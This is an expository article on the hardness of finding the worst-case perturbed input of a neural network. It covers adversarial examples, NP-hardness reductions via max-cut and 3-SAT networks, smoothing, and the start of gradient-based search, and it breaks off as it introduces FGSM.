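# Finding the worst-case input of a neural network: hardness, local search, smoothing and sampling

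## The largest loss within a set of allowed changes

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which training fits to data. A network that classifies images takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each possible label, and its answer is the label with the highest score. Networks that do very well on ordinary images can fail when those images are changed by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the changed images adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made one for the image classifier GoogLeNet by moving each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

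An adversarial example proves that a network can fail near a given input, but it doesn't show how badly. The worst-case problem is to find the allowed change to the input that produces the largest loss. Engineers need the answer to test networks and to train more robust ones. For most networks, no fast method is guaranteed to find this change, so people search for inputs with high loss, try to prove upper bounds on the loss, or replace the maximum with a smoother quantity.

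### Definitions

Write $x$ for an input of $d$ numbers, $y$ for its correct label and $\theta$ for the parameters. A ReLU network alternates affine maps (weighted sums plus a constant) with the function $\max(0,z)$, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, applied to each number separately. With one hidden layer of $n$ neurons and a single output it has the form

$$f_\theta(x)=b_0+\sum_{j=1}^{n}v_j\,\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

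where the weights $w_j, v_j$ and the constants $b_j$ together make up $\theta$. Deeper networks pass the outputs of one such layer on to the next.

The loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ is a number that grows as the network's output gets worse for the label $y$. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label.

The perturbation set $\Delta$ contains the allowed changes $\delta$. Most work uses either a box, in which no coordinate moves by more than a radius $\varepsilon$ (the literature calls it an $\ell_\infty$ ball), or a ball that limits the Euclidean length of $\delta$. On a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, typical box radii are 0.3 for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 8/255 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Robey (2024) also uses these values in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. Small rotations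 and shifts are also reasonable candidates, and Mądry and Kolter list them alongside the norm balls in *Adversarial Robustness*. They call the choice of $\Delta$ an important question but set it aside. Everything below also takes $\Delta$ as given, and each result holds only for the $\Delta$ chosen.

The inner maximisation is the search for the worst allowed change with the parameters held fixed:

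$$M_\theta(x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

The maximum exists whenever the loss is continuous and $\Delta$ is closed and bounded, conditions that Piat, Fadili and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Regularized Robust Optimization*, state explicitly. Several changes may tie for it. Averaging over the data gives the robust objective,

$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right].$$

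Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this formula to describe both attacks and robust training. Attacking a network means solving the inner maximisation, and robust training means minimising $R$ over $\theta$. Because the maximisation is inside the minimisation, the change may depend on the parameters, as if the attacker knew the trained network. Ordinary training is the special case where $\Delta$ contains only the zero change.

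### What a user may want from the maximisation

Someone certifying a network wants the value $M_\theta(x,y)$, the largest loss that the allowed changes can produce, while someone studying the failure needs an input that attains it. Running the network once on such an input gives the value, but knowing the value alone is not enough to identify the input.

A tester looking for bugs often doesn't need the largest loss, only an allowed input that the network gets wrong. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) uses the margin, which is the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one. If the margin is positive anywhere in $\Delta$, the network is not robust at $x$, whether or not a larger margin exists elsewhere. The input with the largest cross-entropy may even be one that the network gets right. Suppose there are three labels, and one allowed change gives probabilities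 of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, with the correct label first. The answer is still right, and the loss is 1.08. Another change gives 0.45, 0.54 and 0.01, which makes the answer wrong but the loss only 0.80. This cannot happen with two labels, because the loss then exceeds $\ln 2$ exactly when the answer is wrong.

Training needs yet another thing, the gradient of $M_\theta$ with respect to $\theta$. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, supplies it. If $\delta^*$ is the unique maximiser, then under mild smoothness conditions

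$$\nabla_\theta\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y).$$

So one can find the worst change, hold it fixed, and differentiate the loss with respect to $\theta$ as usual. When several changes tie for the largest loss, the worst-case loss may not be differentiable in $\theta$, and weighted averages of the gradients at those changes replace the single gradient.

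### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Any allowed input gives a loss no larger than the maximum. Each input that a search turns up is therefore a lower bound on $M_\theta(x,y)$, and the best of a million inputs is still only a lower bound. An upper bound needs an argument that covers the whole of $\Delta$ at once. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, writes the two side by side:

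$$L(\theta,x+\delta_{\text{found}},y)\;\le\;M_\theta(x,y)\;\le\;U(x,y),$$

where $U$ comes from a verifier, a program that proves limits on the network's scores over the entire box. If the two sides meet, the problem is solved. If they do not, nobody knows where in the gap the true value lies.

Verifiers and attacks also bound the share of inputs in a dataset that are robust. The share that a verifier proves robust is a lower bound, and the share that no attack has broken is an upper bound. In one MNIST example from Maleki and Adibi, two verifiers together proved 36% of the inputs robust, and the upper bound was 48%. About one input in eight therefore had neither a proof of robustness nor a counterexample.

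### The easy case: a linear score

For a linear score $w\cdot x$ and a box of radius $\varepsilon$, the bracket closes with a line of algebra. The change adds $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$ to the score. Each term involves only its own coordinate, and none can exceed $\varepsilon|w_i|$, a value it reaches when $\delta_i$ equals $\varepsilon$ times the sign of $w_i$. All coordinates can do this together, so

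$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\;w\cdot(x+\delta)=w\cdot x+\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|.$$

The formula carries over to logistic regression, the standard linear classifier for two labels $y=\pm1$, whose loss is $\ln(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$. That loss only ever falls as $y\,w\cdot x$ rises, so the worst change pushes every coordinate against the label. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, give the result as

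$$\ln\!\left(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|}\right).$$

The inner maximisation has disappeared from the formula, and robust training of a linear model needs no search.

The term $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$ also explains why tiny changes can have a large effect. If the $d$ weights have average absolute value $m$, the term equals $\varepsilon m d$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% when each image was given the worst change in a box of radius 0.25.

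Random changes have much less effect than the worst-case change. Noise drawn uniformly from the box shifts a linear score by zero on average. For an image of 784 pixels with weights all of size $m$, the typical shift at radius 0.25 is about $4m$, while the largest is $196m$. So trying random points in the box is a poor way to estimate the maximum, even for a linear function.

### How one hidden layer creates several maxima

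The derivation worked because the best change to each coordinate did not depend on the values of the other coordinates or on the starting point. This can fail with just one hidden layer. For example, a network with one input and two hidden neurons can compute $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)=|x|$. On the interval from $-1$ to $2$, its global maximum is 2, at the right end. The left end, where the value is 1, is a local maximum, meaning that no allowed point close to it has a higher value. A search that starts at $x=-0.1$ and moves uphill in small steps ends there.

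A network with more neurons can have more local maxima. *Unsupervised Learning of the Set of Local Maxima* (2020) proves that, for inputs on a line, a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with $2m$ hidden neurons can have $m$ chosen points as its local maxima. In higher dimensions, the neurons divide the input space into linear regions. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (Tong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes each region as the set of inputs that activate the same neurons. The network is affine inside a region, so maximising it there is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Maximising it over many regions is hard because of their number and how they fit together. In trained networks, Mądry and colleagues also found many widely separated local maxima of the loss around MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. Most had similar losses, though the researchers could not rule out isolated maxima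 with a much higher loss.

### A network on four inputs

A small network shows the difficulty in full and is easy to check by hand. It takes four inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

$$g(x)=|x_1-x_2|+|x_3-x_4|+2|x_2-x_3|+2|x_4-x_1|.$$

Each absolute value is a pair of ReLUs, since $|z|=\max(0,z)+\max(0,-z)$, so $g$ is a network with one hidden layer of eight neurons. We use $g$ as the loss. The allowed inputs form a box of radius ½ around the point where all four inputs equal ½. The four inputs can be pictured as points on a ring, where each term of $g$ grows with the difference between two neighbours. Networks built from graphs like this are a standard tool for hardness proofs. For example, *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) uses one neuron $\max(0,x_i-x_j)$ for each arrow of a directed graph.

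At $(1,1,0,0)$ the first two terms are 0 and the last two are 2 each, so $g=4$. A nearby allowed point has the form $(1-p,\,1-q,\,r,\,s)$ with $p,q,r,s$ small and not negative, and there

$$g=4-2(p+q+r+s)+|p-q|+|r-s|\;\le\;4-(p+q+r+s).$$

The inequality holds because $|p-q|\le p+q$ and $|r-s|\le r+s$. Every move away from the corner lowers $g$, so $(1,1,0,0)$ is a strict local maximum. The calculation holds as long as none of $p,q,r,s$ exceeds ½, so this corner gives the largest value of $g$ in a sixteenth of the box.

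At $(1,0,1,0)$ all neighbours differ and $g=1+1+2+2=6$. No absolute value in $g$ can exceed 1 on the box, so $g$ can never exceed 6, and this is the global maximum. The whole list of corners is short:

| Corners | Value of $g$ | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,0,1) | 6 | global maximum |
| (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1) | 4 | strict local maximum |
| the eight corners where one input differs from the other three | 3 | not a maximum |
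| (1,0,0,1) and (0,1,1,0) | 2 | not a maximum |
| (0,0,0,0) and (1,1,1,1) | 0 | minimum |

Every local maximum of $g$ is at a corner. As a function of any one input, $g$ is convex with nonzero slopes (±1 or ±3), so if an input is strictly between 0 and 1, moving it in at least one direction raises $g$.

On the straight line from $(1,1,0,0)$ to $(1,0,1,0)$, the value falls from 4 to 3 at the halfway point and exceeds 4 only after two thirds of the way. Checking only points near $(1,1,0,0)$ therefore can't reveal the higher values further along the line. In this example we can check all 16 corners, but a box around a 784-pixel image has about $10^{236}$ corners. If some output weights are negative, the maximum may not be at a corner.

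The upper bound of 6 came from bounding each term separately, and it happened to be exact. For $|x_1-x_2|+|x_2-x_3|+|x_3-x_1|$, the same method gives a bound of 3, but the true maximum is 2 because three numbers between 0 and 1 cannot all be at distance 1 from one another. Proofs that need little computation often lose accuracy in this way, because they bound each neuron using its own worst input even though all the neurons must share one input.

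### What goes wrong when the maximum is missed

When the purpose is to measure robustness, a missed maximum makes a network look safer than it is. Suppose a user of the four-input network requires that $g$ never exceed 5. A search that stops at $(1,1,0,0)$ reports a worst case of 4, so the network passes when it should fail. If the limit were 3.5, the same search would be good enough, because one violation is enough to show that the network fails. Published error rates under attack are biased in the same direction. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a tutorial chapter with code, reports that an ordinary MNIST network makes errors on 1.1% of the test images, and on 70.8% after gradient ascent has altered them within a box of radius 0.1. Because a stronger search might find more errors, 70.8% is a lower bound on the true worst-case error.

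In training, a search that misses the worst case can also give the wrong gradient. Danskin's theorem requires an exact maximiser and, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes, does not strictly apply when the search returns something else. Suppose the four-input network has adjustable output weights, with $a=1$ on the terms $|x_1-x_2|$ and $|x_3-x_4|$ and $b=2$ on the other two. The true worst case is $2a+2b=6$, and its gradient in $(a,b)$ is $(2,2)$. At the false maximum $(1,1,0,0)$, the value is $2b=4$ and the gradient is $(0,2)$. A training step of size 0.1 lowers the true worst case from 6 to 5.2 if it uses the true maximiser, but only to 5.6 if it uses the false one, because it leaves $a$ unchanged. The point $(1,1,0,0)$ remains a strict local maximum as long as $b$ is larger than $a$. If the search keeps returning it until $b$ has fallen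 to 1, the reported worst case falls from 4 to 2, while the true one falls only from 6 to 4.

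## Why no fast method can be guaranteed to find the maximum

Checking every corner of the box solves the problem for the four-input network but is infeasible for an image. Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no method can find the worst input of every network without trying so many points. The proofs are short, and they also show how specially built the hard networks are.

### What NP-hardness means

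We call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists call this polynomial time. The problem's size is the number of bits needed to write down the network and the perturbation set.

The theory deals with yes-or-no questions, so we ask whether some allowed input gives an output above a threshold. Anyone who can compute the maximum can answer this by comparing it with the threshold. For ReLU networks the question is in NP, which means every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) describes the usual proof, which is a list of the neurons that are active at a suitable input. The network is affine on the inputs that fit this list, so a linear program can find the best of them. But $n$ neurons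 have up to $2^n$ such lists, and nobody knows in advance which one to try.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. That class includes many scheduling, routing and packing problems for which people have sought fast methods for decades without finding any. Nobody has proved that none exist (this is the P versus NP question), but most researchers expect that none do. To prove a new problem NP-hard, one translates each instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one. Here, each instance of the old problem becomes a network whose maximum gives the answer to that instance.

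*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether an adversarial example exists near a given input is NP-complete. Deciding that none exists is coNP-complete. An adversarial example is itself a short proof that the network fails, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every robust network, and most researchers expect that there is none. So lower bounds on the worst-case loss are much easier to confirm than upper bounds.

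### The largest cut of a graph

A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines called edges. Colour every point black or white and count the edges whose two ends differ in colour. The largest possible count is the graph's maximum cut, and computing it is a classic NP-hard problem. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, points out that it is also the maximum of a very simple network. The network has one input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 for each point, and computes

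$$g(x)=\sum_{\text{edges }ij}|x_i-x_j|=\sum_{\text{edges }ij}\big(\max(0,x_i-x_j)+\max(0,x_j-x_i)\big).$$

This is a ReLU network with one hidden layer and two neurons per edge.

Let 0 stand for white and 1 for black. At a corner of the box, each edge adds 1 if its ends differ and 0 if they agree, so $g$ is the size of the cut. Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 can't do better. If we hold all inputs fixed except one, each term is constant or V-shaped in that input, so the sum is convex. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, so we can move the input to 0 or 1 without lowering $g$. Doing this for every input in turn leads from any starting point to a corner that is at least as good. The maximum over the box is therefore the size of the maximum cut, so a fast way to maximise networks would solve an NP-hard problem.

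Take the triangle, with three points that are all joined to one another:

$$g(x)=|x_1-x_2|+|x_2-x_3|+|x_3-x_1|.$$

At $(0.8,\,0.5,\,0.1)$ the network's value is 1.4. Moving $x_1$ to 1 raises it to 1.8, and then moving $x_2$ to 0 raises it to 2. Moving $x_3$ to 0 leaves it at 2 and gives $(1,0,0)$, a colouring with one black point and two white ones that cuts two edges. No colouring can cut all three, because the previous section showed that the network's maximum is 2.

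The corner reached by moving inputs to the ends in this way depends on the starting point, so the procedure does not solve the maximum-cut problem. The four-input network of the previous section is the same construction for a ring of four points, with two edges counted twice. Starting from $(0.9,\,0.8,\,0.1,\,0.2)$, the procedure ends at the false maximum $(1,1,0,0)$, where the value is 4, although the true maximum is 6.

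These networks are also convex functions of the whole input. Convexity makes a minimum easy to find, but evidently not a maximum.

### A network that counts satisfied clauses

The other reduction starts from a logical formula, which is a list of $c$ clauses such as "$X_1$ or $X_2$ or not $X_3$". Each clause has three literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. An assignment makes each variable true or false, and it satisfies a clause if at least one of the clause's literals is true. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies every clause, and it is NP-hard.

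Soltanalian's network has one input $x_i$ for each variable $X_i$, ranging from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The value $v$ of a literal is $x_i$ if the literal is $X_i$, and $1-x_i$ if it is the negation of $X_i$. Each clause gets four neurons. Three, one per literal, compute $\max(0,\,v-\tfrac12)$ with output weight $\tfrac23$. The fourth computes $\max(0,\,\bar v-\tfrac13)$ with output weight $-1$, where $\bar v$ is the average of the three literal values.

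At a corner where a clause has $t$ true literals, the first three neurons together add $t/3$. The fourth subtracts $(t-1)/3$ if $t$ is at least 1, and otherwise nothing. The clause therefore adds exactly $\tfrac13$ if the assignment satisfies it, however many of its literals are true, and 0 if not. This gives

$$\max_{x\in[0,1]^d} g(x)=\frac{c-u^*}{3},$$

where $u^*$ is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied, provided that no input inside the box does better than every corner.

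To prove this, round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 (and ½ to 1). Let $r_i=\min(x_i,1-x_i)$ be the distance that input $i$ moves. Since $\max(0,z)=(z+|z|)/2$ and $|v-\tfrac12|=\tfrac12-r_i$, a literal neuron with its output weight contributes

$$\tfrac23\max(0,\,v-\tfrac12)=\tfrac13\,(v-r_i).$$

So the network gives credit for the value of the literal and charges for its distance from a definite true or false. The fourth neuron caps the credit, because $\bar v-\max(0,\bar v-\tfrac13)=\min(\bar v,\tfrac13)$. If $\bar r$ is the average of the three distances, the whole clause contributes

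$$\min(\bar v,\tfrac13)-\bar r.$$

Suppose that the rounded assignment satisfies the clause. Then the clause contributes $\tfrac13$ after rounding, and it cannot have contributed more before. Now suppose that the assignment does not satisfy it. All three literals round to false, so each literal's value is the same as its distance, and $\bar v=\bar r$. Before rounding the contribution was $\min(\bar r,\tfrac13)-\bar r$, which is never positive, and afterwards it is 0. Rounding thus never lowers the contribution of any clause, so it never lowers $g$. (Soltanalian reaches the same inequality by adding up all the clauses at once.)

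Without the penalty for distance, an input could raise the network's output by making a variable and its negation both half true. For example, there are eight clauses that contain $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, one for each pattern of negations. Any assignment fails exactly one of them, so the maximum of the network built from these clauses is $\tfrac73$. Without the penalty, every clause would contribute its full $\tfrac13$ at the midpoint $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, for a total of $\tfrac83$, as if an assignment satisfied all eight. The penalty of $\tfrac12$ per clause lowers this total to $-\tfrac43$.

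The network can reach $c/3$ if and only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula, so a fast exact maximiser would solve 3-SAT. Soltanalian tested the identity on 18 random formulas with 18 to 47 clauses, and a global optimiser agreed with it to within $10^{-14}$. All weights in the network are between $-1$ and 1 and no neuron has more than three inputs, so the difficulty doesn't come from large weights or dense connections.

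The same holds for the losses used in training. If $g$ is the margin of a two-label classifier, the cross-entropy increases with $g$, so both reach their maximum at the same inputs.

### Approximate answers

In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented the verifier Reluplex and proved that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi used that result in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) to show that finding the worst change within a box is NP-hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) that it is hard even to estimate the size of the smallest adversarial change to within a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

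How close a fast method can get to the maximum depends on the network. In the maximum-cut network, a random corner cuts each edge with probability ½, so on average it reaches at least half of the maximum. In the satisfiability network, if the three variables in each clause are different, a random corner satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, because only one of the variables' eight possible settings fails the clause. Johan Håstad's theorem, published in 2001, shows that for any small $\epsilon>0$, it is NP-hard to tell formulas that can be completely satisfied from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction $7/8+\epsilon$ of the clauses. So a fast method can come within 12.5% of the maximum of these satisfiability networks, but it cannot guarantee any fixed improvement on that unless P = NP.

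For ReLU networks in general, no fast method can guarantee an estimate within any fixed factor of the maximum. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) prove this for networks with one or more hidden layers in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, strengthening an earlier NP-hardness result by Froese, Grillo and Skutella. The satisfiability network shows why. Subtracting $(c-\tfrac12)/3$ from its output makes the maximum $\tfrac16$ if some assignment satisfies the formula and at most $-\tfrac16$ otherwise. Even an estimate within a factor of a million of the maximum has the right sign, and the sign determines whether the formula is satisfiable.

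Subtracting a constant moves the zero point without making the search any harder, but the zero point matters when the output is a margin, because a tester wants to know the margin's sign. Cross-entropy loss is always positive, so there we have to rescale: we multiply the shifted output by $6s$ and use it as the margin of a two-label classifier. The largest loss is then above $s$ if the formula is satisfiable and below $e^{-s}$ if it is not. Since $s$ can be any number, no fast method can guarantee a loss within a fixed factor of the largest unless P = NP.

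### The cost of each input and each layer

Both reductions use many inputs, so one may ask whether networks with few inputs are easier. They are, because one can go through all the linear regions. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a flat surface (a hyperplane). $n$ of these surfaces divide a $d$-dimensional space into at most

$$1+n+\binom n2+\dots+\binom nd$$

regions, which is at most about $n^d$. Within each region, the neurons of the next hidden layer are again affine functions of the input, so they divide it further in the same way. Froese and colleagues let $\ell$ count the layers including the output layer, so that there are $\ell-1$ hidden layers, each with at most $n$ neurons. The number of regions is then at most of order $n^{(\ell-1)d}$. Solving one linear program in each region and taking the best result gives the exact maximum.

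The running time below is for a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and a computer that solves a million linear programs per second.

| Inputs $d$ | $n^d$ | Largest possible number of regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^6$ | 500,501 | half a second |
| 3 | $10^9$ | $1.7\times10^8$ | 3 minutes |
| 5 | $10^{15}$ | $8.3\times10^{12}$ | 96 days |
| 10 | $10^{30}$ | $2.7\times10^{23}$ | 8 billion years |

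With three inputs and 1,000 neurons per layer, adding a second hidden layer squares the bound $n^d$ on the number of regions, from $10^9$ to $10^{18}$. For an image of 784 pixels, $n^d$ overstates the number of regions, because 1,000 neurons have only $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$, on/off patterns, which is still far too many to check one by one.

Froese and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than this as $d$ grows. Their reduction starts from a graph whose points are divided into $k$ groups. The problem is to decide whether one can choose one point from each group so that every two chosen points are joined by an edge. The network has only $k$ inputs, one for each group. Each point has a number, and the output has a narrow spike of height 1, made of three ReLUs, wherever an input equals the number of a point in its group. Each edge adds another spike where the sum of two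 inputs equals the sum of the numbers at its ends. The numbers are chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum, so the sum identifies the edge.

Suppose one group has the points 1 and 2, the other has the points 4 and 8, and the only edge joins 1 and 8. The input $(1,8)$ has value 3, with two spikes for the points and one for the edge, at sum 9. The input $(1,4)$ has value 2. With $k$ groups, the maximum is $k+k(k-1)/2$ if a suitable choice exists, and at least 1 lower if not.

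Trying all choices in such a graph takes time that grows like the number of points to the power $k$. The exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, states that the time for 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. It implies that no method for the graph problem has an exponent that grows more slowly than $k$. Since the network has $k$ inputs, the same limit applies to maximising networks, and also to approximating the maximum within any factor. The theorem doesn't rule out a smaller constant in the exponent. Froese and colleagues leave open whether a running time of $n^{cd}$ is possible for some constant $c$ below 1. With $c=\tfrac12$, the $10^{30}$ in the table would become $10^{15}$.

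Depth also makes the problem harder, even with a single input. With one input and one hidden layer, the problem is easy because the output has at most $n$ kinks, and we can check each of them and the ends of the interval. But a single number can encode several choices, and a deep network can decode them. Froese and colleagues build a network that extracts the digits of its input one layer at a time. From 472, for instance, one layer would extract the 4, and the next would extract the 7 from the remaining 72. In the proof, each digit names a variable to set to true, and later layers evaluate a logical formula on those variables. Maximising a ReLU network with one input is therefore NP-hard if the number of layers can grow. Their results also rule out methods whose exponent is of the order of $\ell+d$, so the product of depth and dimension in the exponent is essentially unavoidable.

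Additive models apply a separate ReLU network to each input and add up the results. The inputs don't interact, the same property that made the linear score in the previous section easy to maximise. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that for continuous inputs it is still coNP-hard to check whether fixing some of the inputs guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. If each input can take only a constant number of values, the check takes polynomial time, because one can find the extremes of each small network by trying every value of its input.

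### Small random changes to the weights

The networks in these proofs have very regular weights, such as ½, ⅓ and ⅔. Perhaps the hardness depends on exact coincidences between the weights, and a little noise would remove it. Noise has a similar effect on the simplex method for linear programs. The method can take exponential time on specially constructed problems, but Spielman and Teng showed in 2004 that its expected time is polynomial once small random noise is added to the numbers in the problem.

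Soltanalian proves that noise doesn't help in this way with networks. In the theorem, every weight and constant receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, and is then rounded to a fine grid. An exact verifier is a program that either finds an input breaking a stated bound or proves that there is none. If one ran in expected polynomial time on the noisy version of every network, fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP with a small probability of error, which most researchers consider about as unlikely as P = NP.

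The proof uses Håstad's theorem to create a gap larger than the effect of the noise. With $\epsilon=1/40$, either the formula is fully satisfiable and the network's maximum is $c/3$, or at most 9/10 of the formula's clauses can be satisfied and the maximum is at most $3c/10$. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of $c/60$, or about $0.0167c$, on each side. The noise in a single weight shifts the output by at most a small multiple of its own size, and these multiples sum to at most $23c$ over all the weights. On average, the noise can therefore shift the output by no more than about $0.009c$ at any input, which is less than the margin. The probability that the noise changes the answer is at most $e^{-c/8}$.

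The argument depends on a margin that grows with the network. In one of Soltanalian's numerical checks, networks made of many identical blocks had a defect either in every block or in only one. As the number of blocks rose from 1 to 128, the noise level at which the guarantee held half of the time stayed near 0.0011 with a defect in every block, but fell to about 0.0000085 with only one defect. Noise could therefore still settle cases where the answer depends on a single clause, but it can't make all cases easy.

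Wurm considers the case where an opponent, rather than chance, changes the weights. The question is whether some choice of weights within given small intervals, together with some input, produces an unsafe output. Under standard assumptions, this is harder than verification with fixed weights, even if every neuron computes the identity function, in which case the fixed-weight problem takes polynomial time. Uncertain weights in successive layers are multiplied together, so the problem requires solving polynomial equations instead of linear ones.

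### Choosing robust parameters is harder still

Robust training has to find parameters $\theta$ for which no allowed change does much harm. The yes-or-no version of this problem is whether there is a $\theta$ such that every allowed $\delta$ leaves the network's answer unchanged. Marro and Lombardi prove that this problem is complete for the class $\Sigma_2^P$, even if the network only has to be robust at one input. This class contains the problems that would be in NP if one could get the answers to other NP problems instantly. Most researchers believe it is strictly larger than NP. If they are right, even a machine that solved every inner maximisation instantly would not make robust training fast in the worst case.

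The theorem allows restrictions on which parameter settings are valid. Without any, the question would be trivial for most networks, because setting all the weights to zero makes a network give the same answer everywhere, and so makes it perfectly robust. In practice, the restriction comes from wanting the network to be accurate too. Marro and Lombardi suggest that the difference between the two problems is one reason attacks so often defeat new defences. This is plausible, but a worst-case theorem can't show that this is the cause.

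### Cases where a fast method exists

Enumeration is practical for networks with two or three inputs and few layers, as the table shows. Some controllers that act on a handful of sensor readings may be in this range, but image classifiers are far outside it. Enumeration is also easier if most neurons are stable, meaning that each is either always active or always inactive on the perturbation set. If only $s$ neurons can switch, there are at most $2^s$ patterns to try, which is about a million for $s=20$ and $10^{15}$ for $s=50$. Shrinking the perturbation set usually makes more neurons stable. If the output never falls when an input rises, the maximum over a box is at the corner where every input is largest.

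Sinha and colleagues take a different route, and change the problem. Instead of a strict limit on the change, they subtract a penalty for its size:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\Big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|^2\Big],$$

where $\|\delta\|$ is the Euclidean length and $\gamma$ sets the price of moving. Suppose that the loss is smooth in the input, in the sense that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. Then the loss curves upwards by at most $\beta$ in any direction, while the penalty bends it downwards by $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is larger than $\beta$, the expression in brackets is strongly concave. It has a single peak, and gradient ascent approaches this peak at a geometric rate from any starting point.

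The drawback is that the solution stays close to the original input. Take $L=\sin 2\delta$ with one input, for which $\beta=4$. The nearest peak of the loss is at $\delta=0.79$, where $L=1$. With $\gamma=5$, the penalised problem has one maximum, at $\delta=0.32$, where the loss is only 0.60. With $\gamma=0.5$, the maximum moves out to $\delta=0.70$, but a search may stop at one of the other local maxima that now exist, such as the one near $\delta=-2.1$.

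The penalised maximum also gives an upper bound for the problem with a strict limit. If $P$ is the penalised maximum, every change of length at most $\varepsilon$ has a loss of at most $P+\gamma\varepsilon^2/2$. This bound is exact if the penalised solution has length $\varepsilon$. In the example with $\gamma=5$, it is exact for $\varepsilon=0.32$, but for $\varepsilon=0.79$ it gives 1.88, although the true maximum is 1.

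Standard ReLU networks don't qualify, because their gradient jumps at every kink and no finite $\beta$ exists. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activation functions instead, but smoothness alone does not make the problem easy. Replacing each ReLU in Soltanalian's network with the smooth function $\tfrac{1}{100}\ln(1+e^{100z})$, which exceeds $\max(0,z)$ by at most 0.007, shifts the output by less than $0.014c$. This is within the margin of $c/60$, so the smooth network is just as hard to maximise over the box. The large penalty makes the problem easy by effectively excluding changes far from the input.

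Sinha and colleagues claim guarantees only for small to moderate robustness. When they lowered the penalty on MNIST to allow larger changes, the inner problem was no longer strongly concave for more than 10% of the images, and they describe their method in that setting as a heuristic like the other methods. The guarantee also doesn't extend to a penalty on the largest change in any one coordinate, which would correspond to a box, because that penalty doesn't add downward curvature in every direction.

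### What the theorems leave open about trained networks

These results all concern the hardest networks of a given size. The proofs construct networks that encode graphs and formulas, but don't show that training on real data would ever produce anything like them. Marro and Lombardi point this out, and add that an average-case theory would need assumptions about the data and the learning algorithm that are difficult to work with. Soltanalian's theorem comes a little closer to practice because it covers every network in a small random neighbourhood of a hard one, but those neighbourhoods still surround networks that somebody designed. NP-hardness also concerns how computation time grows with network size, so it doesn't rule out solving the problem exactly for a particular network, which exact verifiers often do.

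For the maximum to be easy to find in trained networks generally, they would need some property that the hard examples lack. Froese and colleagues show that small weights and sparse connections are not enough, since the hard networks they construct with one hidden layer have both. Having few linear regions that are easy to list would be enough, but Froese and colleagues say it is unclear which natural assumptions would ensure this, or whether trained networks satisfy them.

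Some evidence suggests that trained networks are easier to search than the theorems' worst case. Marro and Lombardi compared a pool of seven attacks with exact solutions on small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacks searched for the smallest change to an input that alters the network's answer, and on average they overestimated its size by between 2.04% and 4.65%. These errors are far smaller than any worst-case guarantee could ensure. However, the comparison is only possible on networks small enough for an exact solver, so it provides little evidence about large ones.

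## Searching by gradient ascent from several starting points

In practice, people look for the worst input by gradient ascent on the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the slope in all $d$ coordinates, and computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. This makes the search feasible for networks that are far too large for an exact solver. Gradient ascent finds local maxima, and running it from several starting points lowers the risk of ending at a poor one.

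### One step in the direction of the sign

The simplest version takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It treats the loss as linear over the whole box and uses the solution for a linear score, with the gradient at $x$ in place of the weights:

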